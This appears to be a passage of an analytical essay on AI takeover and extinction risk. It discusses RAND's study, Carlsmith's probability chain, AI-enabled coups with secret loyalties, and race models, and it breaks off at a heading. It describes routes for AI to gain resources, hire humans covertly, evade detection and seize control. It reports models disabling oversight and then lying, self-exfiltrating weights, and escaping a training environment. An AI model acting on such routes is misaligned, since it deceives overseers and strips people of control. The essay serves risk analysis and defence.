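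A system can also earn resources or persuade people to hand them over. It might sell software, trade, do remote work or talk someone into lending it money. This is hard to police, because each sale may be lawful and an AI that runs a business has to make money anyway. Luuk thinks well-designed institutions can limit what persuasion achieves. If two officials must approve a transfer separately and one of them needs a physical key, fooling just one official is not enough. That works for a bank or a power station, but not for private individuals, who can give away their savings without anyone else's approval.

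Finally, a system can *take* resources, for example by breaking into accounts or copying itself onto other people's machines. This is the most alarming way to gain resources but also the easiest to recognise as wrong, so people are likely to respond once they notice. A patient system might therefore earn as much as it could before taking anything.

### Experiments and approvals

Luuk argues that intelligence speeds up the search for new capabilities less than many people imagine. In his simulation, an agent looks for useful ideas among useless ones and tests them one at a time. If r is the share of available ideas that are useful and β is the agent's intelligence, between 0 and 1, its chance of picking a useful idea is

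π = β + (1 − β) × r.

When one idea in ten is useful, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a useful one 91 percent of the time, and an agent with a β of 0.1 does so 19 percent of the time. The cleverer agent is therefore 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards nine (0.9/0.1) but never exceeds it.

A test takes the same amount of time whoever runs it. In Luuk's physical scenario, where each test took 100 times as long as in the digital one, even an agent that always chose the best available idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. When he added steps that required authorisation, the cleverer agent's lead in the digital scenario fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

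Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. If an ordinary agent needs 90 days to search and a clever one needs 10, the clever one is nine times as fast. If both must also wait 40 days for approval, it is only 2.6 times as fast. The wait helps people mainly by giving them 40 days to notice what the agent is doing, provided somebody is looking, and only a little by reducing the ratio.

Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration, not a model of real systems. His agents can't forge an approval, invent a quicker test or run a thousand tests at once, but a superintelligence would presumably try all three. He also concedes that purely digital actions, such as automated financial transfers, may leave no time to respond, so he wants the most dangerous ones to require physical steps, such as a person turning a key.

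Pessimists may reply that every complex system has a flaw and a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that, if so, restricting access would be futile and only alignment could protect people. But he denies that superintelligence guarantees this outcome, because the AI must also obtain the information and access it needs to exploit the flaw, and act before anyone repairs it. Whether it can do so depends on the target. A valve that somebody has to open by hand is much harder to attack than one that can be opened over the internet.

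### What RAND found

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) is one of the few detailed attempts to work out what an AI would physically need to kill everyone. Vermeer's team hypothesized that AI is not conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute that hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could do this and left aside whether it would try.

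The RAND team was most confident about nuclear weapons, finding no plausible way for a nuclear war caused by AI to end in extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the three causes the team considered: a government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. In Scientific American, Vermeer explained that even the worst choice of targets would throw up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

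Other researchers are less sure. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a study in *The Lancet* that names both dangers as extinction threats this century but rates each as unlikely. This may be close to Vermeer's view, since Vermeer says only that a nuclear war would "most likely" leave survivors.

The RAND team could not determine whether a pandemic caused by AI was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. If an AI did cause such a pandemic, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

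The atmospheric case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. RAND's team called deliberate, extreme heating of the planet "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but could not say what AI would contribute to it. Someone would have to run industrial production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitors. RAND therefore found a physical means of extinction but did not show that an AI could use it.

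The verdicts may be too reassuring when taken separately. The team acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Vermeer concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction if it lacked any one of four things: that objective, control of physical systems, the ability to persuade people and conceal its actions, and the ability to operate without people. He thought someone might create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Still, he opposed halting AI development because people care a great deal about its likely benefits.

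### Whether an AI would have to hurry

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, responded within weeks in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that people had already thought of. Its main point was that an AI could first take control as conquerors usually do, by showing enough strength to end resistance rather than by killing everyone. The AI could then take as long as it wanted to cause extinction, if it wanted extinction at all.

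The Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants.

The example supports the claim that an attacker can take control with few deaths, but it doesn't explain how the attacker became so strong. Germany had an air force, and its army was already deep inside the country. An AI would first have to acquire something comparable. The occupation also ended after five years, because powerful armies remained outside the occupied territory. An AI that controlled a single country would face a similar threat, unlike one that controlled the whole world.

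A commenter objected that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied methods of extinction and not loss of control. This objection fairly defends the study. But Vermeer also said that an AI without all four capabilities would fail, and that claim depends on the order of events.

| RAND's requirement | Killing everyone quickly | Extinction after winning control | Disempowerment without extinction |
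|---|---|---|---|
| An objective of extinction | Needed | Not needed if the AI is indifferent to human survival | Not needed |
| Control of key physical systems | Needed on a global scale from the start | Enough to defeat resistance, then more | Enough to stop people from taking power back |
| Persuasion and concealment | Needed until the attack is over | Needed until control is secure | Often needed for a takeover; concealment may be unnecessary if people hand power over |
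| Operation without people | Needed almost at once | Needed before the last people die | Not needed |

The requirement of an objective looks weakest. RAND's finding that extinction could not happen by accident covers only its three scenarios, each of which requires sustained, deliberate effort. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing the forests where those species lived. An AI seeking land and energy for some other purpose could do the same to people, as could the AI-run industry that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people would resist once they saw their farmland disappearing, so extinction as a side effect probably requires that they have already lost the power to stop it.

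An AI would still need some control of physical systems, but it would not need the means to kill everyone at first. Control of the electricity supply or the loyalty of an army might be enough, and it could build the rest later. Once nobody could resist the AI, it would no longer need to hide.

To disempower people, an AI would not need to aim for their extinction or be able to survive without them, because it could keep them alive and employ them. It would still have to make its control permanent, and the Observatory does little more than assert that people would probably not regain control. The Observatory says an AI might have billions of years to carry out its plans, but people would have just as long to find a weakness.

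### Dependence on human maintenance

Today's AI systems depend on people to generate electricity, cool data centres, replace failed parts and manufacture chips. A system that killed or alienated those people would soon stop working. A misaligned AI with any foresight would therefore have a strong reason to keep the human economy going, at least until machines could do this work.

An AI's dependence on human maintenance may not give people control over it. Maintenance workers could stop an AI by refusing to work, but only if they knew what it was doing and enough of them refused together. Many would need their wages to support their families, and some might approve of how the AI was running things.

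People also come to depend on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but has no other way to run its hospital or payment network. They argue that an off switch works if people can identify the danger in time, reach the parts responsible, and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Tested backup systems and staff who remember how to work without AI would help with the last condition.

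In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND team warned that if robots take over much of the repair work, there could be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. Dependence on human maintenance is a protection now, but companies will weaken it whenever they automate another maintenance job.

### The sceptical case about physical power

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks many predictions of doom exaggerate what intelligence can do. In a white paper, *The Myth of AGI*, and a later *Journal of Cyber Policy* article, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he rejects the idea that superior intelligence would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources. He counts this idea among three connected fallacies behind the fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any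 intellectual task a person can.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to take this view seriously. Intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do many other things that AI systems may not have much of, and nobody has shown that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh them. There may also be little room to improve on human performance. A superintelligence can't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a designer twice as clever as any human could hardly make a much better fork. If winning a war or running a coup also leaves little room for improvement, superhuman strategy would add less than people fear.

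The usual answer is that an AI without a body can get people to do physical work for it. The Observatory suggests that an AI might rob banks or cryptocurrency exchanges online and use the money to hire people, or shape what people read until they no longer wanted to resist. Companies already recruit, instruct and pay remote workers whom no manager has met. A worker who rents a warehouse or assembles a part need not know the project's purpose, or that the client is a machine. The Observatory accused RAND of neglecting this option in the pathogen case. That seems unfair, because the study, as The Sociable reports it, allows for either human help or capable robots.

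An AI that hired people to act for it could be discovered, because banks check identities, tax offices ask where money comes from, and workers talk to one another. A larger project would involve more people who could expose it. The AI would also need a way to get people to obey. A general can win battles without doing much of the fighting because soldiers accept the authority behind the orders. An AI would need some substitute for that authority, such as money, threats or a human front man.

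Mueller is surely right that no amount of intelligence gives unlimited physical power. This would refute the claim that a superintelligence could do anything from a single computer, but it matters less for the argument about takeover, which requires only that AI systems end up with more usable power than the people and machines opposing them.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's term for such superiority is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder completely dominate the world. Whether a system has this advantage depends on its opposition. A system that could have taken over the world of 1990 might fail against governments equipped with nearly equal AI.

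A system acting alone would need a decisive strategic advantage over everyone, including rival AI systems. A very large lead in capability could provide one, and faster self-improvement makes such a lead more likely. Luuk describes two other ways the system could gain this advantage quickly. The world might already contain a device that could cause a catastrophe and is protected by only one weak barrier, or the decisive power might be entirely digital. If the system instead had to invent a new physical technology, he expects the necessary experiments to slow it down.

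AI Impacts separates this from a slower route, in which many AI systems accumulate power and resources because they are better at getting them. If AI systems controlled 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their holdings grew by 10 percent a year while everything else grew by 3 percent, they would control half after about 70 years. At 30 percent a year, it would take about 20. No single system would need a decisive advantage. But people would have decades to change the rules on what machines may own or manage, so AI systems would gain control this way only if people failed to do so.

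Many systems could also act together quickly, in which case no single system would need the advantage on its own. They might not have to conspire. Sienicki and Sienicki note that systems with the same underlying model, data or instructions can make the same mistakes at the same time. A million copies of one misaligned model might all judge that it was time to act. Systems with different goals could instead hold one another back, but if they fought, humans probably would not end up in control.

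AI Impacts compares advanced AI with corporations, which also pursue goals that differ from the public's and are better than any individual at gathering resources, yet have not taken over the world. One likely reason is that corporations consist of people, who can resign, refuse orders or inform the police. A corporation staffed mostly by AI would lose much of that restraint, so the comparison is reassuring mainly about organisations that still need human employees.

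### How much access systems have in 2026

AI agents can already browse the web, run code and, where operators provide payment details, spend money. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, resisting shutdown and gaining access to real-world systems. Axios adds that some agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

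A system can also gain more access than its developers intended. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 because a system had escaped from a closed training environment.

No robot could yet do general work in September 2025, when Vermeer and colleagues wrote that many problems remained before general AI models for robots would be practical. But they thought it plausible that someone could build a generally capable robot in the near future. Such a robot would have to be very reliable to do long jobs. If a job required 20 actions in a row and the robot had an independent 96 percent chance of succeeding at each, it would complete the job without an error only about 44 percent of the time.

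Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues were concerned more with how many robots there will be than with any one robot. They warned that millions might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile power or a misaligned AI. Their count includes drones and self-driving vehicles. These could do great damage but could not rewire a power station or run a chip factory, so an attacker who seized them all would still need human technicians.

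Vermeer and colleagues expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. They recommend that manufacturers build specialised robots where possible and that governments require minimum levels of security. They would also ban combinations of abilities that pose excessive risks, and are particularly worried about robots with mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. A world full of specialised robots would be harder for an AI to run without people, but Vermeer and colleagues warn that such restrictions could make a country's industry less competitive.

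## Which combinations of properties suffice for a takeover

Superintelligence, agency and access to the physical world must each be combined with other properties before people lose power. For example, the danger from a million robots depends on what directs them. Researchers have proposed several lists of the properties that a takeover would require in combination.

### Capability, propensity and environment

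The most widely backed list comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts. It concerns "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three factors would allow this:

- *Sufficient capabilities*. The systems are able to undermine human control. Relevant abilities include planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and making copies of themselves.
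- *Harmful propensity*. They tend to use these abilities in ways that lead to a loss of control, either because they are misaligned or because somebody instructs them to.
- *An enabling environment*. People deploy them where they have, or can gain, the opportunity to cause harm.

Capabilities are therefore not sufficient without a propensity to use them. Three features of the AI's environment also matter. *Criticality* is the importance of the systems it interacts with, *access* is the channels and resources it can use to affect the world, and *permissions* are the actions it has authority to take. Suppose an electricity company uses one model both to answer customers' questions and to balance its grid. The model has the same capabilities and propensities in both jobs, but it can cause a blackout only when it is balancing the grid.

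This framework is hard to disagree with, partly because it is almost true by definition. It counts a capability as sufficient only if that capability could undermine human control. The framework still rules out arguments based on ability alone, and RAND's four requirements for extinction fit it well. It does not specify how much of each factor a takeover would need, and one factor may make up for another. For example, a very persuasive system could talk its operators into giving it wider permissions, but a mediocre system would not need to persuade them if it already ran the payment network.

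In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described early forms of these capabilities in laboratory tests. In one, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own weights (the numbers that define it) to a new server. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

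The report also said that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", and that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. That assessment is now out of date. By November 2026, the best public models in METR's tests succeeded about half the time at tasks that take skilled people more than a full working day. This removes one reason for reassurance, though it is easier for a model to finish a long programming task than to operate for months while people try to stop it.

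The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 had all three factors on a small scale. But a software project is much less critical than a power grid, and the test gave no evidence that the model could have kept running against the testers' wishes.

### What European regulators examine

The European Union's guidance for AI companies uses a similar division. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers of the most advanced models must consider "propensities" and "affordances" as well as capabilities. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives planning and self-replication as examples of capabilities, power-seeking and collusion with other systems as examples of propensities, and powerful tools,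 weak security and a very large number of users as examples of affordances. Providers must also update their assessment if new tools materially change what a model can do, which helps with the problem that an ordinary program can turn a model into an agent.

The EU AI Act uses a much cruder test to decide which models need this scrutiny. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The presumption covers a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations and only answers questions, but not one that took 9 × 10^24 and runs a bank's payments.

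Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that companies allocate computing power before training begins, so they can tell early on that a model will cross the threshold. Nobody can measure the propensities of a model that does not exist yet. The threshold is therefore a defensible way to choose which models to examine, but it would be a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

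Euronews (2025) reports that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and wanted the EU to raise it. Raising it would exempt more models without any assessment of how they behave or what they are connected to.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But CSET points out that the Code lets providers decide how much risk is acceptable, as long as they do so in advance, so a company could assess all three factors correctly and still release a dangerous model.

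### Carlsmith's six premises

Neither framework includes an estimate of how likely a takeover is. Carlsmith tried to make one by giving each of his six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% |
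| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some of the deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

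Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5 percent.

These figures are from April 2021. When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, he gave only a new total. He also warned against taking the numbers too seriously. The result ranged from about 1 percent with optimistic values for every premise to about 40 percent with pessimistic ones.

Carlsmith's first three premises describe conditions (capable planning systems, strong incentives and difficult alignment), and the next two describe what happens under them. On his figures, the conditions lead to permanent disempowerment by 2070 with a probability of 0.65 × 0.40, or 26 percent. The combination would therefore not guarantee a takeover, but a one-in-four risk is enough to make it a serious threat, which is the sense of "suffice" used here.

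The other 74 percent depends largely on how people respond. Carlsmith expects people to see smaller failures first, and notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing power. Serious accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people have so far refrained from cloning humans. But climate change remains unsolved, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus on it by the 1980s.

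Two combinations would leave people much less room to respond. In one, a single agent has a decisive strategic advantage, a long-term goal that conflicts with human interests, and some channel to the outside world. Carlsmith's later analysis of incentives implies that this agent would need only a slight preference for taking over.

In the other combination, no system dominates, but nearly all of the most capable ones are misaligned and seek power, and together they drive most scientific and economic growth. Carlsmith calls the human position in this case "tenuous" and compares it with that of chimpanzees, who have little power over their future although no single human rules the world. This combination depends on alignment failing widely, because if some of the strongest systems were loyal to people, they could help people resist.

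The estimate also depends on the date. Companies now sell agents that plan, and AI has settled mathematical problems that defeated the best humans, so the first two premises look much safer than they did in 2021. Anyone who treats them as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 10 percent.

The risk has doubled in this calculation without any change of opinion about alignment.

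### Whether multiplying the steps misleads

Some critics think that dividing an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". It can happen, for example, when the steps have a common cause and people fail to take this into account.

Suppose a takeover requires four steps. If alignment turns out to be hard and governments respond badly, each step has a 90 percent chance of happening. If things are easier than that, each has a 10 percent chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each step has a 50 percent chance when we consider it alone. Multiplying these figures gives

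0.5^4 ≈ 6 percent.

But the steps tend to happen together or not at all. The true probability is

0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 33 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Once the first step has happened, we are probably in the hard case, so the second has an 82 percent chance. The third then has an 89 percent chance and the fourth 90 percent. Multiplied by the first step's 50 percent, these also give 33 percent.

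Carlsmith made each of his probabilities conditional on the earlier premises, but he admits that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe after learning that those premises were true. His 40 percent for permanent disempowerment is perhaps the easiest figure to question. It is conditional on alignment having proved difficult, people having deployed misaligned systems anyway, and those systems having done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Raising it to 80 percent would double his total to about 10 percent.

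People may also be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. If someone never goes above 95 percent, splitting an argument into twenty premises limits its conclusion to at most 36 percent, however strong the argument is. Carlsmith restated his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This suggests that the number of premises did not distort his answer, but the evidence is weak because, as he says, he had grown used to his original figures.

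A chain of premises also covers only one kind of route to takeover. Systems without strategic awareness might seek power, or someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity despite little financial incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for takeovers that do not fit all his premises.

Arguments with few steps raise the opposite worry. A vivid story can seem likely because its parts fit together, although every added detail makes it less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the Soviet Union and the United States would then break down. They asked another group about the break in relations alone. The first group gave a higher probability, which cannot be right because the break could also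 happen for other reasons.

Carlsmith has a similar doubt about his own argument, which strikes him as "a very specific way things could go". He adds that stating an argument in a few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that some outcomes do require many conditions.

Both worries seem justified, but they do not show whether 5 percent is too high or too low. They are reasons to list the steps, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and then add the other routes. Carlsmith deliberately excludes one large route from his total, the cases in which AI gives the wrong people power.

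### An obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands

A superintelligence that has no goals of its own and does exactly what its operator asks is aligned in one sense. Its lack of goals protects nobody if the operator wants absolute power, because the operator supplies the goal. The operator may also supply money, passwords, legal authority and people who are used to following orders, all of which a misaligned AI would have to obtain for itself.

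In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try. The AI would only have to be better than top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks, not at everything.

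First, AI could replace the people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only two people, that chance rises to 81 percent.

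AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*. The head of an AI project could order its systems to make their successors secretly loyal to one person, and each generation could pass this loyalty to the next. If the army later bought those systems, it would be giving military power to AI loyal to that person. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

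Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. This is more likely if self-improvement gives one project a large lead. Some coups have needed only a few battalions, provided they could keep other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how these factors interact. The US government puts one man in charge of a centralised AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a secret loyalty to him into every later system. Tests fail to detect this loyalty. The army deploys the systems, and robots surround the White House.

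A vivid story like this can make its steps easy to overlook. If it has six steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has about a 26 percent chance. However, the broader threat does not depend on this particular plot, because a president or a general could follow a different one.

A coup in one country would not by itself be an existential catastrophe. Other countries might have comparable AI, and dictatorships have usually ended. But Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best first step to ruling the world might be a coup in the country that leads in AI. An obedient AI workforce could also make the regime unusually stable, since strikes would lose much of their force and the ruler could replace even loyal supporters. Obedient AI therefore suffices for a permanent tyranny only if its operator wants one and has a large enough lead to overcome everyone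 else.

### Alignment to whom?

Aligning an AI system with its operator does not remove this threat and may make it worse, because a would-be dictator has much less use for a system that might pursue its own plans. An obedient system can still be misaligned with society, but its developers could test it for obedience and find nothing wrong.

Developers could instead train AI to refuse. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter proposed building systems that have some notion of a good purpose and resist attempts to subvert it. Another replied that this could be irreversible, because if a powerful system resisted changes to its values and those values turned out to be terrible, people could not correct them.

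The dilemma may be less severe than it sounds, because a system could refuse to help with a coup without resisting correction or trying to run the world itself. It might still be hard to train a system to tell an illegitimate order from a legitimate one, particularly when the person giving the order also controls its training. Developers sometimes make "helpful-only" versions that refuse nothing, so insiders would have an obedient system even if customers never did.

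To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties, monitoring what they do and protecting them from tampering. These measures would also help prevent a takeover by misaligned AI. A coup could itself make an AI takeover possible. One participant in the discussion observed that the coup's leader would have to trust AI to seize power and could hardly ask other people to supervise the AI, since most of them would oppose the plan.

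Another participant suggested that a coup might be the lesser evil. If rule by one person destroyed a tenth of the future's value and rule by AI destroyed all of it, a coup that ruled out an AI takeover would seem preferable whenever the chance of one exceeded 10 percent. But the two risks are connected. If AI seized a country and obediently handed it to the coup's leader, alignment had probably gone well, and an AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway. The coup would then mostly have replaced a future in which nobody seized power.

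An operator who wanted mass death would need less than a would-be dictator, who would need a loyal army and have to govern a country afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can cause severe harm even through systems with little autonomy, since people can do the planning. Killing everyone would be much harder. A pathogen would probably leave survivors, and its maker might be among the dead, so the AI or its machines would have to kill the survivors without further instructions. Human extinction through misuse may therefore require an AI with considerable agency, although a catastrophe that kills millions does not.

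### The properties compared

The table sorts each property by its part in an AI takeover and in misuse.

| Property | Sufficient on its own? | Role in takeover | Role in misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No: it may lack harmful goals or access | Aggravating: many less capable systems could succeed together | Aggravating: expertise in one field may be enough |
| High capability in areas that bring power | No: it may serve people well | Necessary: otherwise people would win | Necessary, but only in the areas the plan requires |
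| Agency and goal-directedness | No: a chess engine has a goal and harms nobody | Necessary: the systems themselves must act | Aggravating: people can plan and act, but an agent saves them work |
| Misaligned power-seeking | No: a weak system would fail | Necessary: people did not mean to give up this power | Not necessary: an obedient system will do |
| Alignment difficulty | No: people could decline to build the system | Aggravating: careful developers fail more often | Mixed: it makes refusal harder to train, but also makes AI a less reliable accomplice |
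| Opacity | No: a system nobody understands may be powerless | Aggravating: it hides warning signs | Aggravating: it hides secret loyalties |
| Self-improvement and speed | No: progress may level off or preserve good goals | Aggravating: people have less time to correct faults | Aggravating: one group may gain a large lead |
| Access and resources | No: they do nothing without someone to use them | Necessary, but the system may gain them itself | Necessary, but the operator may already have them |

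## Market dynamics compared with the properties of AI systems

People turn capable AI systems into agents and connect them to money and machines, often because they expect a rival to do it if they don't. These market dynamics could contribute to an existential catastrophe by giving a superintelligent system advantages it would otherwise lack, such as wide access and careless owners. They could also gradually push people out of power, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

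### How competition supplies the missing conditions

A superintelligence that only answers questions stays fairly harmless as long as its owners are patient, but competition pressures them to move faster. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to companies that let AI decide, because AI works faster, never tires and costs little to copy. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few comparable rules when they use AI.

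This pressure can transform an industry even if no manager changes her mind. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One has people approve every important decision and grows by 10 percent a year, and the other lets AI decide and grows by 20 percent. After ten years the first company has 30 percent of their combined business, and after twenty years it has 15 percent.

Competition gives companies a good reason to test for everyday faults and a much weaker reason to test for the worst ones. Customers leave a company whose agents delete their files, so ordinary reliability is profitable. But customers can't see a small chance of catastrophe, and most of the harm would fall on other people. If the catastrophe were bad enough, no customers or courts would remain to punish the company.

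### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

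A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

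s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, they take fewer precautions when there are more teams, enmity is greater, or μ is smaller. A small μ means that cutting corners helps a team more than skill does.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
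|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so with an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. Teams that don't know how close their rivals are cannot adjust their precautions in this way.

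This result weakens the case for laboratories publishing how capable their systems are. However, the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and real laboratories would need to know each other's capabilities to check that everyone was keeping to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest agreements, along with mergers and efforts to build trust.

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

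The percentages are only illustrations, because the model assumes much of what a sceptic would dispute. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, that the winner takes everything, and that every team knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. Real companies disagree about the danger, and some precautions also improve the product.

### Whether the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma

People often call the AI race a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Conitzer tests this description with a game in which two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to both players. If both start, the damage adds up.

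| | The other player starts | The other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2r for each | 1 − r for you, −r for the other |
| You refrain | −r for you, 1 − r for the other | 0 for each |

Starting changes your own result by 1 − r whatever the other player does, so it pays whenever r is below 1. Both players would prefer that nobody started if 1 − 2r is negative, which means that r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when

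1/2 < r < 1.

Below 1/2, both players gain when both start. Above 1, a player harms itself by starting, so neither would start if it understood the danger.

Perhaps either every such process would end humanity or none would, in which case a second one adds no risk. Each player then gets 1 − r if both start, and the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is above 1, the game is a *Stag Hunt*, in which neither player wants to start alone but each would join in if the other had already started. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one tenant is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well do the same, because a flammable house would burn down in either case.

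Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. We can extend his game so that a second process adds only a fraction a of the first one's damage, making the total (1 + a) × r. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between 1/(1 + a) and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 1/a. If a is 0.5, we get four cases.

| Expected damage r | What the players do | What would help them |
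|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Both start, and both gain | They need no help |
| 2/3 to 1 | Both start, and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | An agreement with penalties, since each would gain by cheating |
| 1 to 2 | Each starts only if it expects the other to (Stag Hunt) | Good evidence that the other is refraining |
| Above 2 | Neither starts | Accurate knowledge of the danger |

The table covers only the two players. If most of the damage falls on everyone else, two companies could both gain from a decision that is terrible for the world.

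It also assumes that the players agree about r, but a single optimist can end cooperation in a Stag Hunt. Suppose one company estimates r at 0.25 and starts. A second company that estimates r at 1.5 would never have started first, but its best response is now to start too. A race could therefore include companies whose leaders sincerely think it is reckless.

Conitzer thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice. He suspects that habit is part of the problem, as it would be for tenants who were used to lighting tiny candles and could now buy only very large ones. There is also no single moment when someone decides to start self-improvement, but he points out that people could create a clear decision point by defining a red line.

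### What the laboratories did in 2026

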